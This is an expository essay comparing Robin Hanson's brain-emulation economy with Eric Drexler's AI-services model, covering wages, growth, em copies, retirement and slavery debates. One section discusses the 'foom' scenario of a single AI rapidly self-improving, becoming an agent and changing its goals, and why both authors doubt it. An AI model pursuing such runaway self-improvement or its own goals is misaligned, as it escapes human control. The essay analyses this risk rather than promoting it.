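# Brain-emulation economies and economies of AI services: Hanson's Age of Em compared with Drexler's services model

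## The two pictures and the terms they use

Brain-emulation economies and economies of AI services are two proposals for how an economy might run once machines can do most human jobs. In the first, the workers are computer models of particular human brains, which firms copy and run in large numbers. The economist Robin Hanson describes this economy in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). In the second, people rely on a growing stock of AI systems that each perform a bounded task, and nobody needs to build one general-purpose artificial mind. The engineer Eric Drexler describes this one in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

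### Two ways to design a bridge

Suppose a city wants a new road bridge. In Hanson's economy, the city hires engineers who are ems. An em (short for emulation) is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. This em began as a scan of a human structural engineer's brain. It trained for bridge work once, and every later copy starts with that training in memory. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams together, so the city hires the engineer along with the geologist and the manager who trained with her.

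The team works in a virtual office at perhaps a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical. A year of design work takes a little under nine hours. Hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, so that year of work costs about as much as it would at human speed. When the load calculations need checking, the engineer makes a spur, a copy that does one short task and then ends or retires. Hanson thinks spurs would do most em work. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns on the job is lost.

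In Drexler's economy, AI services design the city's bridge instead of hired workers. A human official, acting as the client, describes the bridge to a conversational service in words and sketches. Another service turns the description into a formal specification, with loads, span and budget, and prompts the official for details where the description is vague. A design service then generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the specification and repeats the process. Other services check for flaws, and a model that predicts what people would disapprove of filters out designs with bad side effects. The official receives several options with estimated costs and risks, and picks one.

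Drexler sketched this sequence for engineering design in general, and the bridge is an example. He sees the client's involvement as valuable, because finding out what people want is part of designing anything. No component has the task of improving itself or of steering the world beyond the design.

Drexler also points out that human engineers already divide design work into much the same stages, and a team of ems presumably would too. The economies differ in their unit of work, meaning what a buyer copies, hires and pays for. Hanson's unit is a whole worker or team, while Drexler's is a single task.

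### What an em is, and what making one takes

In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared making an em to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer could watch the program, guess how it works and write a replacement. Or she could write an emulator, which makes the new computer look like the old one to the program, so she doesn't need to understand the program. Hanson proposes the emulator approach, with the brain as the old computer.

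Emulating a brain takes three technologies: a brain scan with enough spatial and chemical detail, a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals, and cheap, fast computers that can run a great many such models in parallel. Hanson judged none of them good enough yet, but thought all three probably would be within roughly a century. In a talk on the economics of emulation, he added that a cell model must cover changes in the cell's internal state as well as the signals it sends out. With these technologies, the builders can fit the scan to the cell models and connect them as the original brain was connected, without needing a theory of thought or memory.

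Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes inside it. An emulation, such as an em, has to implement the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

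Zanichelli and colleagues also want something that is missing from Hanson's list: recordings of activity in the living brain. A wiring diagram alone leaves many of a model's settings open, and nobody yet knows how to infer function reliably from structure. The recordings have to come before the mapping, because mapping at this resolution means preserving a dead brain chemically and cutting it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. (Hanson, too, expects the first scans to be destructive.)

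Researchers disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. Modeling neurons and their connections may be enough, or an emulation may also need hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells, or even individual molecules. If molecules matter, two of Hanson's three requirements, the scan and the cell models, become much harder to meet. The largest brain map so far, reported in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), is of a male fruit fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, cautioned that "we have not uploaded flies".

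Hanson assumes that the problem has a cheap solution. Much of his book also depends on the assumption that brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an em's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. His workers therefore stay recognisably human. They keep mostly human desires, including some that no longer serve any function, and they form attachments. Each belongs to a clan, his word for all the ems copied from one original human.

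### Services, agents and instances

An AI service is an AI capability defined by the task it performs, with limits on its scope, time and resources. Its client may be a person or another program, and most sizeable services would use narrower ones. Broad knowledge does not by itself give a service broad goals. Drexler's favourite example is a first-rate translation system, which might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but only to turn one text into another.

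Drexler's services model, which he published under the name Comprehensive AI Services, includes services that build new services. If a bridge design had an unusual deck and no existing service could simulate how it behaves in wind, development services would build a simulator, test it and put it to use. Drexler argues that general intelligence amounts to this open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In his model, the services have this ability collectively, and no single system needs to have it.

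An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to reach goals in the world. Every em is an agent, because the person it emulates was one, while a service may or may not be. Drexler doesn't object to agents as such. A self-driving car has to act on the road, and he lists stable, task-oriented agents among the things that development services could build. But he denies that anyone needs a general-purpose agent to get general capabilities. He thinks people picture advanced AI as a mind because human minds are the only high-level intelligence they know. The essay *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by someone who has followed his work for more than a decade, calls this rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his view.

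An instance is one running copy of an em or of an AI model, but the two kinds differ in how they learn. Ten instances of the bridge engineer share a past and then diverge, because each learns only from her own projects. Ten instances of a design service can stay identical throughout a job, because developers can separate learning from performance. They pool the data from all ten, train a new version, test it and swap it in. Drexler emphasizes that people learn as they perform and gain experience individually, whereas for AI systems learning while working is optional and knowledge can be downloaded.

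### Words for pay

Economists call a machine a substitute for the labour it replaces and a complement to the remaining labour it makes more valuable. One machine can be both. The checking service in the bridge example replaces a junior engineer who used to go through the calculations. It may also make an official with good judgement more valuable, because she now has a larger number of sound designs to judge between. An em of that official could both check the calculations and exercise the judgement, so it is a much closer substitute for her than the checking service is.

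A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker going. For an em, that cost is mainly hardware, energy and space. Hanson expects almost all em wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of subsistence level because firms can copy workers cheaply. He calls ems poor in this sense, though they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. Clients pay a price rather than a wage for a service's work, since a service doesn't need to earn a living.

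### The two authors

Hanson has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years in artificial intelligence research at Lockheed and NASA. He then earned a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology and became an economist at George Mason University. Edge's *K. Eric Drexler* credits Drexler with pioneering the study of nanotechnology in its original sense, building things with molecular machinery, which he brought to a general audience in *Engines of Creation*. According to his *About the Author*, he is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, where he works on the geopolitical implications of advanced AI. Both men have held positions at the Future of Humanity Institute.

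Hanson and Drexler also both argue against a well-known forecast, which its critics and defenders alike call "foom", in which one AI system suddenly outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, breaks it into its assumptions. An AI finds a way of improving itself far faster than any earlier method, and the method keeps working across many kinds of task and many orders of magnitude. The AI also turns from a tool into an agent, and its goals change radically. Hanson puts the probability of all this happening at "much less than one percent". He had earlier argued about foom at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in a debate they later published as a book. One of his reasons for doubting foom, recorded in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, is that innovation consists mostly of small advances, with only an occasional big one. In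 *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson adds that one AI getting out of control would not obviously endanger the whole world.

Hanson doubts the sudden leap itself. Drexler also rejects the forecast, but he accepts that AI could speed up AI research until progress has "no obvious limits". He doubts that this would happen inside one machine, because the research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for better network designs, none of which needs a system that can do everything. Combining them in a single self-modifying agent would make the engineering harder and, he argues, gain nothing.

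### A forecast and a recommendation

*The Age of Em* and *Reframing Superintelligence* make different kinds of claims, and the same evidence can affect them differently. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and uses standard physics, economics and other social science to forecast the society that would result. Where theory leaves something open, he picks the value that is most likely or simplest to analyse, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, since otherwise there would be little demand for em labour.

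Hanson told Horgan that the scenario may not happen, and that any scenario with at least a one per cent chance deserves its own book. A reader can therefore doubt that ems will ever exist and still find the economics sound, or the other way round. The book's advice, such as speeding up research on cell models and holding assets that do not depend on wages, does depend on the forecast.

Drexler's report presents the services model as both description and prescription. The model describes what developers were already doing when he wrote, which was delivering AI for particular tasks such as recognising faces, steering cars and playing Go. This description assumes nothing about how fast or in what order automation proceeds. Drexler also advises developers to keep to that pattern as their systems approach and pass human ability, because he thinks it avoids the classic risks of self-modifying agents.

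Drexler calls it fortunate that his description matches his recommendation, since developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that does not slow them down. If developers start building general agents, the description will not fit those systems, but the recommendation may still be good advice. Even an accurate description would not show that the pattern it describes is safe.

### Four questions

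The comparison covers four questions. The first is whether the natural unit of work is a whole mind with its own memories and wishes, as in Hanson's account, or a task that ends when the client has the result, as in Drexler's. The second is what happens to pay when employers can copy workers or buy tasks one at a time. The third is whether people could keep their income in Hanson's scenario, where they no longer earn wages and live like retirees on what they own, and their control in Drexler's, where they remain the clients who decide what gets done. The fourth is why two writers who both dismiss the runaway machine see such different dangers in what they expect instead.

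## 1994–2008: What happens to wages when workers can be copied

Hanson first made his wage argument in *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy*, where he called ems "uploads". As in *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumed that ems would arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, and he asked what employers would have to pay for their work.

### A lawyer considers a copy

In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an em who works as a contract lawyer. She would keep her job, her spouse and her painting, and the copy would start with only the memories and skills they share. The lawyer doesn't care whether there are more of her, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living. She agrees if the copy's wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

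The copy doesn't need savings, because when lawyers earn well above that minimum, a lender can advance the price of her new brain and body. She can repay the loan from her wages and still find life worthwhile. The same is true of each further copy until the wage for contract law falls to the lawyer's minimum. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them are copies of one woman, and many of the earlier lawyers have lost their work.

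High pay attracts human workers too, but a new human lawyer takes decades to raise and train, while a copied em is already trained. If no em knew a trade yet, Hanson expected lenders to pay for one to learn it, provided the wage covered the cost of learning. He thought the early stages might still be slow, because people learn most jobs by working beside others, and the first ems would have mostly human colleagues, who work at human speed.

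At first, pay falls to the least that some capable em will accept. That might be quite comfortable, but Hanson argued that it would not stay so. Ems who accept low pay make more copies, and a copy inherits its original's attitude to work far more reliably than a child does. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who value life even when it is hard, since they are the most likely to repay. Over many rounds of copying, pay would move towards a subsistence wage. Selection favours whatever earns a line of copies the best long-term return, so Hanson expected ems to lose "frills" but keep the leisure that makes them productive, rather than become as poor as possible.

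### An illustrative example

As an invented example, suppose the hardware for one em costs $60,000 and rents for 40 per cent of that price, or $24,000, a year. Power and space cost another $6,000 a year, so running an em costs $30,000 a year.

If contract lawyers earn $90,000 a year and renting the hardware to run a trained copy costs $30,000, whoever runs one gains $60,000 a year. Others then run copies too, and the wage drops. Copying is still profitable at $50,000, when a new copy earns $20,000 more than it costs, but it stops at $30,000, when there is no profit left. If the wage fell below $30,000, owners would put their hardware to other uses until the wage recovered.

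If the price of hardware then halves, rent falls to $12,000, power and space still cost $6,000, and pay settles at $18,000. A human lawyer who needs $25,000 a year to live could get by on the old wage but not on the new one. Two more halvings would take pay to $12,000 and then $9,000, closer to the $6,000 for power and space, which cheaper hardware doesn't reduce.

Forty per cent is a steep rent, and a formula in Hanson's 2001 paper explains it. The owner of a computer gives up the interest on the purchase price and also watches the machine lose value as new ones get cheaper. The rent has to cover both:

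rent = price × (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall)

With interest at 5 per cent and hardware prices halving every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year, the annual rental rate is 40 per cent. Most of this em's pay therefore covers the hardware's loss in value. Hanson expected interest rates to climb in a fast-growing em economy, which would raise the rent. But even if the rental rate doubled to 80 per cent, pay would fall back to $30,000 two years later, once hardware prices had halved again.

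### Refusals, cartels and talent

Pay falls this far only if enough ems agree to copying, they compete with one another, and nobody can effectively limit how many copies they make. Hanson conceded that some ems, perhaps most, would turn down the lawyer's bargain, but this makes little difference because a few who accept can fill the trade with copies. He added in a footnote that there must be enough of these ems that they "can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high".

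Collusion is the more serious difficulty. Hanson expected some clans to decide centrally how many copies to make, and to charge more than running cost to recover the expense of training, as software firms do. In the example, a clan might hold its lawyers' pay at $40,000. If it demanded $90,000, another clan could borrow money, train a lawyer and undercut it. Competition between clans would therefore keep pay near running cost plus a contribution to training.

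That answer is weaker if there are few clans, and Hanson thought that copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all jobs. A given trade might then have only a handful of clans, which could agree on a price more easily than a large number could. A successful cartel would also protect human workers. If no client could hire an em lawyer for less than $60,000, a human lawyer could charge that much too. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) examines how copies act as a group.

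Governments might limit copying by law. Hanson argued in 1994 that a ban in one country would only move the work to another, and that people might copy ems in secret even under a world government. In 2008 he added that the potential wealth would create a large black market unless enforcement were global and draconian. The wage argument fails if these political judgements are wrong. It depends much less on whether ems are free or owned, since an owner renting out copies makes the same calculation as an em who borrows to make one.

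Ems would also differ in ability. Hanson expected early ems to threaten programmers' jobs sooner than janitors', because early ems would lack good bodies. A thousand copies of one mind may also think too much alike for creative work, although uniform quality could help the reputation of a clan of copies in a trade like contract law. Exceptional talent would earn little extra, because copying makes it plentiful. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib in 2016, Hanson argues that firms today hire fewer lawyers relative to janitors because lawyers cost more, and that they would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors if the two cost about the same. Pay would still vary to cover the cost of training, but differences in talent would mostly affect which minds firms copy.

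Caplan called the Malthusian model the centre of Hanson's book. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan thought the model had failed colossally to explain the last few centuries of human history, but would apply once people could copy minds like software.

### When machines raise human wages and when they lower them

In *The economics of brain emulations* (2009), Hanson complained that technologists mostly predict the social effects of new technologies from amateur intuitions about society. He had already tried using a standard economic growth model instead. He announced an early version in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) and finished the paper as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* covers any machine that can do human work, whether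 an em or an AI written from scratch.

In the simplest version, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. Ordinary computers complement human labour, but a machine intelligent enough to replace a person counts as labour. While such machines cost more than they could earn, nobody builds them, and human wages rise in step with output per person. Once hardware is cheap enough, investors keep building the machines until a worker's wage equals the rental price of the hardware. After that, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices, so they halve every two years if those prices do.

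This version makes the change abrupt, because machines go from replacing nobody to being able to replace everybody. Hanson therefore built a second version with a continuum of jobs ordered by human advantage, which is how many times as productive a person is as one unit of computer hardware. Computers do every job below a certain border, and people do the rest. The jobs complement one another, so a computer that schedules a hospital's operating theatres well makes the surgeons' time more valuable. But within any single job, computers and people are substitutes.

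At the border an employer gets equal value for money from either, which fixes the human wage:

human wage = rent of one unit of hardware × human advantage at the border

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hardware rents for $12,000 a year and a person is three times as productive at the border job. The wage is $36,000. The rent then halves to $6,000, and computers take over more jobs until the border job is one at which a person is eight times as productive. The wage is now $48,000, even though people do fewer kinds of work. But if hardly any remaining job gives people an advantage greater than eight, halving the rent again lowers the wage to about $24,000. Wages can keep rising only if human advantage has no upper limit and rises steeply enough across the last jobs.

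Hanson's equations also explain the turning point in a second way. Human wages grow as fast as output per person, minus the rate at which the human share of jobs shrinks. When computers go from doing 10 per cent of jobs to 20 per cent, the human share falls by a ninth, and growth can easily make up for it. When computers go from 90 per cent to 95 per cent, the human share falls by half, which is harder to offset.

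Hanson allowed for one exception, since customers may want certain services from a real human, perhaps for status. If people keep spending a constant share of output on such services, human wages rise with the economy even after machines can do everything else.

The 2001 paper therefore already models tasks rather than whole minds, at least in the part that determines wages. Hanson didn't explicitly distinguish ordinary computers from human-level machines, and the hardware doing a given job could be running an em or one of Drexler's services. So wages can fall without copied people, provided that machines eventually come close to matching people at nearly every job, their prices keep falling, and customers don't insist on a human.

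Ems affect how suddenly wages change. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, Hanson pictured tasks as a landscape and machines as a rising sea, with the tasks people do best on the highest ground. As machines take over some jobs, the remaining ones become more valuable. The mass-produced car, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands in the 1920s and raised that of machinists and designers. Ems have nearly the same abilities as people on most tasks, so those tasks form a wide plateau in Hanson's landscape, and a small fall in the cost of ems would let them take over a vast number of jobs at once. AI services that developers build one task at a time may replace workers more gradually.

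Machines could take over jobs quickly even if the human advantage over them rose gradually from one job to the next. Hanson considered a case in which that advantage triples between the job a quarter of the way up the range and the job three quarters of the way up. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, machines would go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years. That growth rate is far above anything in recent history, so the example describes a change that is already under way.

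The model has gaps that matter for the comparison with Drexler. It assumes that employers can divide work into jobs, assign each to a person or a computer, and combine the results at no cost. It therefore can't be used to determine whether hiring a whole mind is more efficient than hiring out a single task. Hanson also acknowledged leaving out the creation of new kinds of jobs, which might give people more work in which they keep an advantage over computers.

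### Why the economy would grow faster

Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to capital. If a is one third, doubling the capital while the number of workers stays fixed raises output by only 26 per cent. The next 26 per cent requires another doubling, which takes twice as much new machinery as the last one. Returns diminish because there are too few workers to use the extra machines. Hanson (2012) remarked in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that a person with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than a person with 500.

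If factories can make workers as well, labour can grow with capital. Doubling both doubles output. With a fixed number c of workers for each unit of capital, L equals cK and the formula becomes

Y = A · c^(1−a) · K

When workers can be copied, each new unit of capital, with its workers, adds as much output as the one before. So an economy that invests a constant share of its output can keep growing at a constant rate even if technology never improves.

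Hanson's 2001 model is more cautious than this. He gave labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. They add up to 0.77, so doubling all the inputs raises output by about 71 per cent, and lasting growth needs better technology, cheaper computers or more people. The steady growth rate is

g = (technology growth + labour exponent × population growth + computer exponent × rate of fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − other-capital exponent − computer exponent)

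Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1 per cent a year, that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and that computer prices halve every two years. Before machines can replace people, the numerator of the growth formula is about 2.1 per cent and the denominator is 0.48, so the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can do human work, labour's exponent of 0.25 is added to that of computers, which rises to 0.27. The numerator becomes about 10.4 per cent and the denominator 0.23, so the economy grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. Most of the increase comes from the falling price of computers, which now lowers the cost of the whole workforce instead of a small part of the capital stock.

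These results depend heavily on the inputs. If some jobs remain exclusively human and keep a labour exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. If all the exponents are a fifth larger, it is less than six months. Hanson also tried a variant in which technology improves with production experience. In that variant, cutting labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated without limit. He set the variant aside to keep his estimates conservative. The direction of the change is much better supported than any of the doubling times.

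By 2008 he was writing of an economy that doubles every week to every month, a figure he reached by a different route. He looked at how long past economies had taken to double. For hunters and gatherers, measured by population, it was about a quarter of a million years, for farmers about 900 years, and for industrial society about 15. Each new era thus grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the last, and he supposed that the next might do the same. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, so the published range is faster than its own multipliers imply.)

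In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson also gave reasons why human-level machines could cause such a jump. Making workers in factories and retiring them as demand required might alone double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and wider use of computers would speed up their improvement. He didn't calculate a doubling time from these causes, so the estimate of weeks rests on a pattern with only two earlier transitions. He wrote that it would be foolish to confidently expect the pattern to continue, and also foolish to ignore it. Hanson later noted on his blog that the magazine had made his opening bolder. His last draft said that a break as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions "may" follow, but in the printed version he expected a bigger one.

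### Lower pay in a richer economy

Wages can collapse while output grows rapidly because the number of machine workers grows even faster than output. Total wealth rises, but wealth per worker falls if ems are counted as workers. Humans who owned nothing would have only a wage that no longer covered their food. But in both the 1994 article and the 2001 paper, Hanson argued that human incomes could rise quickly if people kept a constant share of all capital, including the loans that ems repay from their wages. For example, $100,000 of shares that kept pace with an economy doubling every 18 months would be worth $1.6 million after six years if the owner spent none of it.

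*The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009), a response to Hanson's papers, singled out the second assumption, that ownership is widespread, under the heading "Everyone a Capitalist". The wage model does not ensure this, and without it people who had lost their wages could not keep buying what the economy produced. In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify their assets early and look for ways to sell shares in their future wages. He expected that some would not, and would then demand help. He thought politicians would do better to tax ems and compensate the losers than to ban copying, but noted that such a tax, measured per copy, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

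## 2016: Work, human retirement and law in The Age of Em

Hanson's early papers explain why the pay of copied workers would fall to about the cost of running them. In *The Age of Em* he uses that result to work out the rest of the economy, including whom firms would copy, how fast the copies would run, what would happen to them in old age, and how people with ordinary brains would live alongside them.

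### Choosing, training and copying

A very small number of people would supply nearly the whole workforce. Hanson said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". In his chapter summaries, he expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, whose members are about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. A mediocre lawyer's brain needs as much hardware as a brilliant one's, so a firm that can copy the best lawyer has little reason to run the tenth best. The first volunteers for scanning would be at the peak of their careers, with skills employers could use at once. Later scans would be of younger people, who learn better.

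Each clan would go by a single name, such as John. It would negotiate its members' pay, invest for them, share liability for their actions, and coach them using the experience of millions of similar copies. An employer who had hired Johns before would know what to expect from the next one. Hanson thinks the leading clans would know each other very well and discriminate against rarer ones. That would make it harder for a newcomer to undercut a clan that held out for high pay.

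Copying also changes what training is worth. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview Hanson gave while writing the book, he broke the wage for a job into three parts:

wage = cost of running the em + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job

The em in the earlier example costs $30,000 a year to run. If training it for a year's work as a tax lawyer costs $3 million, the training adds $3,000 to each copy's wage when spread over a thousand copies, and only $3 when spread over a million. With a million copies, a firm could afford to train twenty candidates and copy only the best, which would raise the training cost to $60 a copy. This is why Hanson expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who hardly vary. The saving mostly disappears in a trade that needs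 only ten workers.

### Speeds and spurs

Hanson thinks the cost of running an em is probably proportional to its speed, from a millionth of the human rate to a million times it, so employers can match an em's speed to its job. An em steering a supertanker can be slow, but one operating a tiny, fast factory has to be fast too. Managers would run fast so that they could deal with many slower subordinates in turn.

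Hanson derives the typical em speed, a thousand times the human rate, from the length of a career. Brains become less adaptable as they gain experience, so he gives an em a useful working life of about a century of subjective time. He also assumes that the economy doubles every month, and jobs change as it grows. At a thousand times human speed, a month lasts about 83 subjective years, so an em can spend most of its career in one trade before the trade changes.

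Speed also explains why ems would crowd into a few dense cities. Light takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to an em at the typical speed. Conversation in virtual reality would start to lag much beyond that distance. The cities would be hot, and pipes for cooling fluid would take up about half their volume.

Short-lived spurs would do most of the work in these cities. An em who works eight hours a day also needs hardware for the sixteen hours it spends resting. A spur that works eight hours and stops needs a third as much hardware time for the same work, or half as much if ems work twelve-hour days, as Hanson thinks they might. Spurs suit jobs in which nothing learned today will be useful tomorrow. When a reader of Caplan's blog asked why anyone would keep an em running after it had finished a task, Hanson replied on Econlib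 that workers in many jobs learn over time about their customers, tools and suppliers.

Spurs could do things that no human employee can. Suppose one em wants to persuade another to back a deal but can't reveal her reasons. Each puts a spur into a sealed virtual room, where her spur explains everything to his. Only a yes or a no leaves the room, and the spurs then end, so neither can reveal her reasons.

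Hanson expects ems to accept the end of a spur, seeing it as an afternoon they chose not to remember rather than a death. In *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's reviewer was unconvinced, since each spur would be a fully aware person with its own identity. The reviewer saw a large potential source of conflict, but conceded that a rebel with a few hours of computing time could do little. Hanson's clans would also have selected people who are comfortable with the arrangement, because those who refuse it cost two or three times as much per hour of work.

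### How ems grow old

After a subjective century or more, an em can no longer compete with younger ones. It can end, go into storage, or retire to a slower speed. A year of experience costs no less at a slower speed, but the em pays for it over far more calendar time, during which its savings can grow.

If an em at the typical speed retires to human speed, its monthly bill falls to a thousandth. If its savings double every month along with the economy, it needs a fund no bigger than one of those reduced bills, because each month's growth covers the next bill and leaves the fund intact. That is the cost of running the em for one subjective month of a career that lasts about a thousand, so even a worker close to subsistence could probably save that much.

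Hanson told io9 that low interest rates, revolutions or wars could spoil this plan. Instability is the harder problem for anyone living at a slower speed, because the working ems go through nearly three years of politics during one day for a retiree at human speed. Biological humans would have the same problem, and Hanson's hopes for them depend partly on retired ems having it too.

### Who would own an em

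Supply and demand determine the price of an em's work, but not who keeps the money. Hanson doesn't rule out slavery, but he argues that it would bring owners little profit, because em wages would be near subsistence and slavery was historically most profitable where free workers earned well above that level.

The argument follows from how owners make money. Econlib's article on the economics of slavery gives an owner's income as the slave's output minus the costs of subsistence, maintenance and management. If the em that costs $30,000 a year to run does work worth $31,500, and supervising it costs $1,000, its owner clears $500. A small drop in output from an unwilling em would wipe out that profit. But Hanson expects wages within roughly a factor of four of running costs, which leaves room for pay of $60,000. Some of that gap would repay training, which an owner would also have to fund, but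 an owner could profit by taking the rest. The argument is therefore strong only if pay settles near the bottom of his range.

Hanson adds a second reason in his 2016 blog post *The Future of Slavery*. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. A galley slave controls none of these. Other slaves chose how to do their work and kept some of what they earned, and a debtor picks her own job but owes part of her pay. Hanson thinks full control works for rowing and cotton picking but suits few complex jobs, where a worker's initiative matters. He concludes that a debt contract would give investors all they need for most em work without harming motivation.

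Some of the history behind this is doubtful. Hanson wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and made up about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some statements in the review wrong and others contestable, beginning with that passage. Slaves were about a third of the population of the American slave states in 1860. Hanson's point about complex jobs doesn't depend on the figure, but his reassurance that most people in history were not slaves is weaker without it.

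Hanson also concedes that if the law allows slavery and someone enslaves even one productive em, with or without its consent, copies of it could fill every job in which slavery is profitable. A thief who steals a copy could torture it for secrets or make it compete with the original, so Hanson expects ems to guard against mind theft and to treat it as an outrage.

Hanson doubts that minimum wages would work, for the same reasons he gave against bans on copying. A city with a minimum wage of $60,000 would compete with cities where the same em costs $30,000, and an em with a business in the first city could secretly run copies of itself and keep the difference. He expects the em economy to grow fastest in the few places that regulate it least, and he expects those places to dominate soon.

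### Would firms choose docile minds?

Caplan thinks Hanson has misjudged which minds people would copy. He argues that employers would choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In a later post, Caplan (2016) predicted that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

Caplan reasons that most people would feel no more sympathy for ems than for other non-humans, and that the law would reflect this. Humans would control which brains were copied and the conditions the copies woke up in. Past slave owners had to limit punishment because they didn't know how much a slave could produce, and impossible quotas led to pointless killing. With ems, an owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much that mind could produce, and then punish any later copy that fell short.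 Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a good outcome.

Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour. He thought the best guide to em work is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan replied on Econlib that research on motivation covers workers who can quit. His counterexample was Stalin's nuclear physicists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. His objection to the research is fair, but the example is weak evidence that terror works, since American physicists had built the first bomb without it.

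Supervision is a more serious obstacle. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who checks on typical ems once a day leaves them alone for three or four years of their subjective time, about as long as the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. The owner could use Caplan's test runs to learn how well an em can do a uniform task, but if the task later changed, he could no longer use them to judge whether the em was doing its best. He could appoint ems as overseers, but would then have to trust those overseers.

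Hanson found that personality researchers group docility with passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and that neurotic people are less productive. The productive people he knows aren't robot-like at all. Caplan doubted at least 90 per cent of the book's details, then lowered the figure to 80 after checking five pages. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages Caplan had chosen and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19. Six of those came from the assumption that ems are robot-like.

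Most of the economy described so far would work the same way with docile ems, as Hanson points out in *My Questions For Bryan*. His examples include low wages, spurs, careers that depend on speed, and training a few copies and using many. Docility matters much more for human owners. In a final assessment on Econlib, Caplan argued that people would stay in charge of robot-like ems, but that ems with human psychology would "probably do terrible things" to the first generation of people they met.

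### Living on assets

Biological humans earn no wages in Hanson's economy, except for a few whom rich people might employ as servants for status. They live away from the em cities and support themselves from what they own. Hanson is optimistic because humans owned everything the em economy grew from, including the land, shares, bonds and patents. Their share of total wealth would fall as ems accumulated savings, but the total would grow so fast that humans would still become much richer.

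Suppose the economy doubles every month for a year, prices of ordinary goods stay the same, and three people own different things when their wages stop.

| Starting position | After a year with no spending | After a year spending $2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in assets that double monthly | about $41 million | about $33 million |
| $10,000 in assets that double every two months | $640,000 | about $336,000 |
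| No assets | nothing | cannot pay the first month's bills |

Twelve doublings multiply the best asset by 4,096 and six multiply the slower one by 64. A small difference in starting wealth can decide whether someone gets rich or goes broke. Someone who spends $2,000 a month and starts with $2,000 in the fast-growing asset has $4,000 at the end of the month, and $2,000 again after her expenses. If she starts with $3,000 she is a millionaire within the year, and if she starts with $1,000 she is broke after a month.

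Caplan objected to Hanson's description of these people as "marginalized". He wrote that nobody would use that word for foragers and subsistence farmers if they owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, and that nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling the cars. Hanson replied that he was using the words of people who worry about no longer being at the centre of events. They also disagreed about the human share of income, which Hanson expects to fall slowly and Caplan expects to stay at 100 per cent because ems would own nothing.

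Both descriptions treat humans as if they were a single owner. In *Robots-Took-Most-Jobs Insurance*, Hanson notes that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages. Caplan's comparison with shareholders fits only those who own shares. The rest might get charity from other humans, and Hanson told io9 that charity from ems might consist mainly of the chance to become an em.

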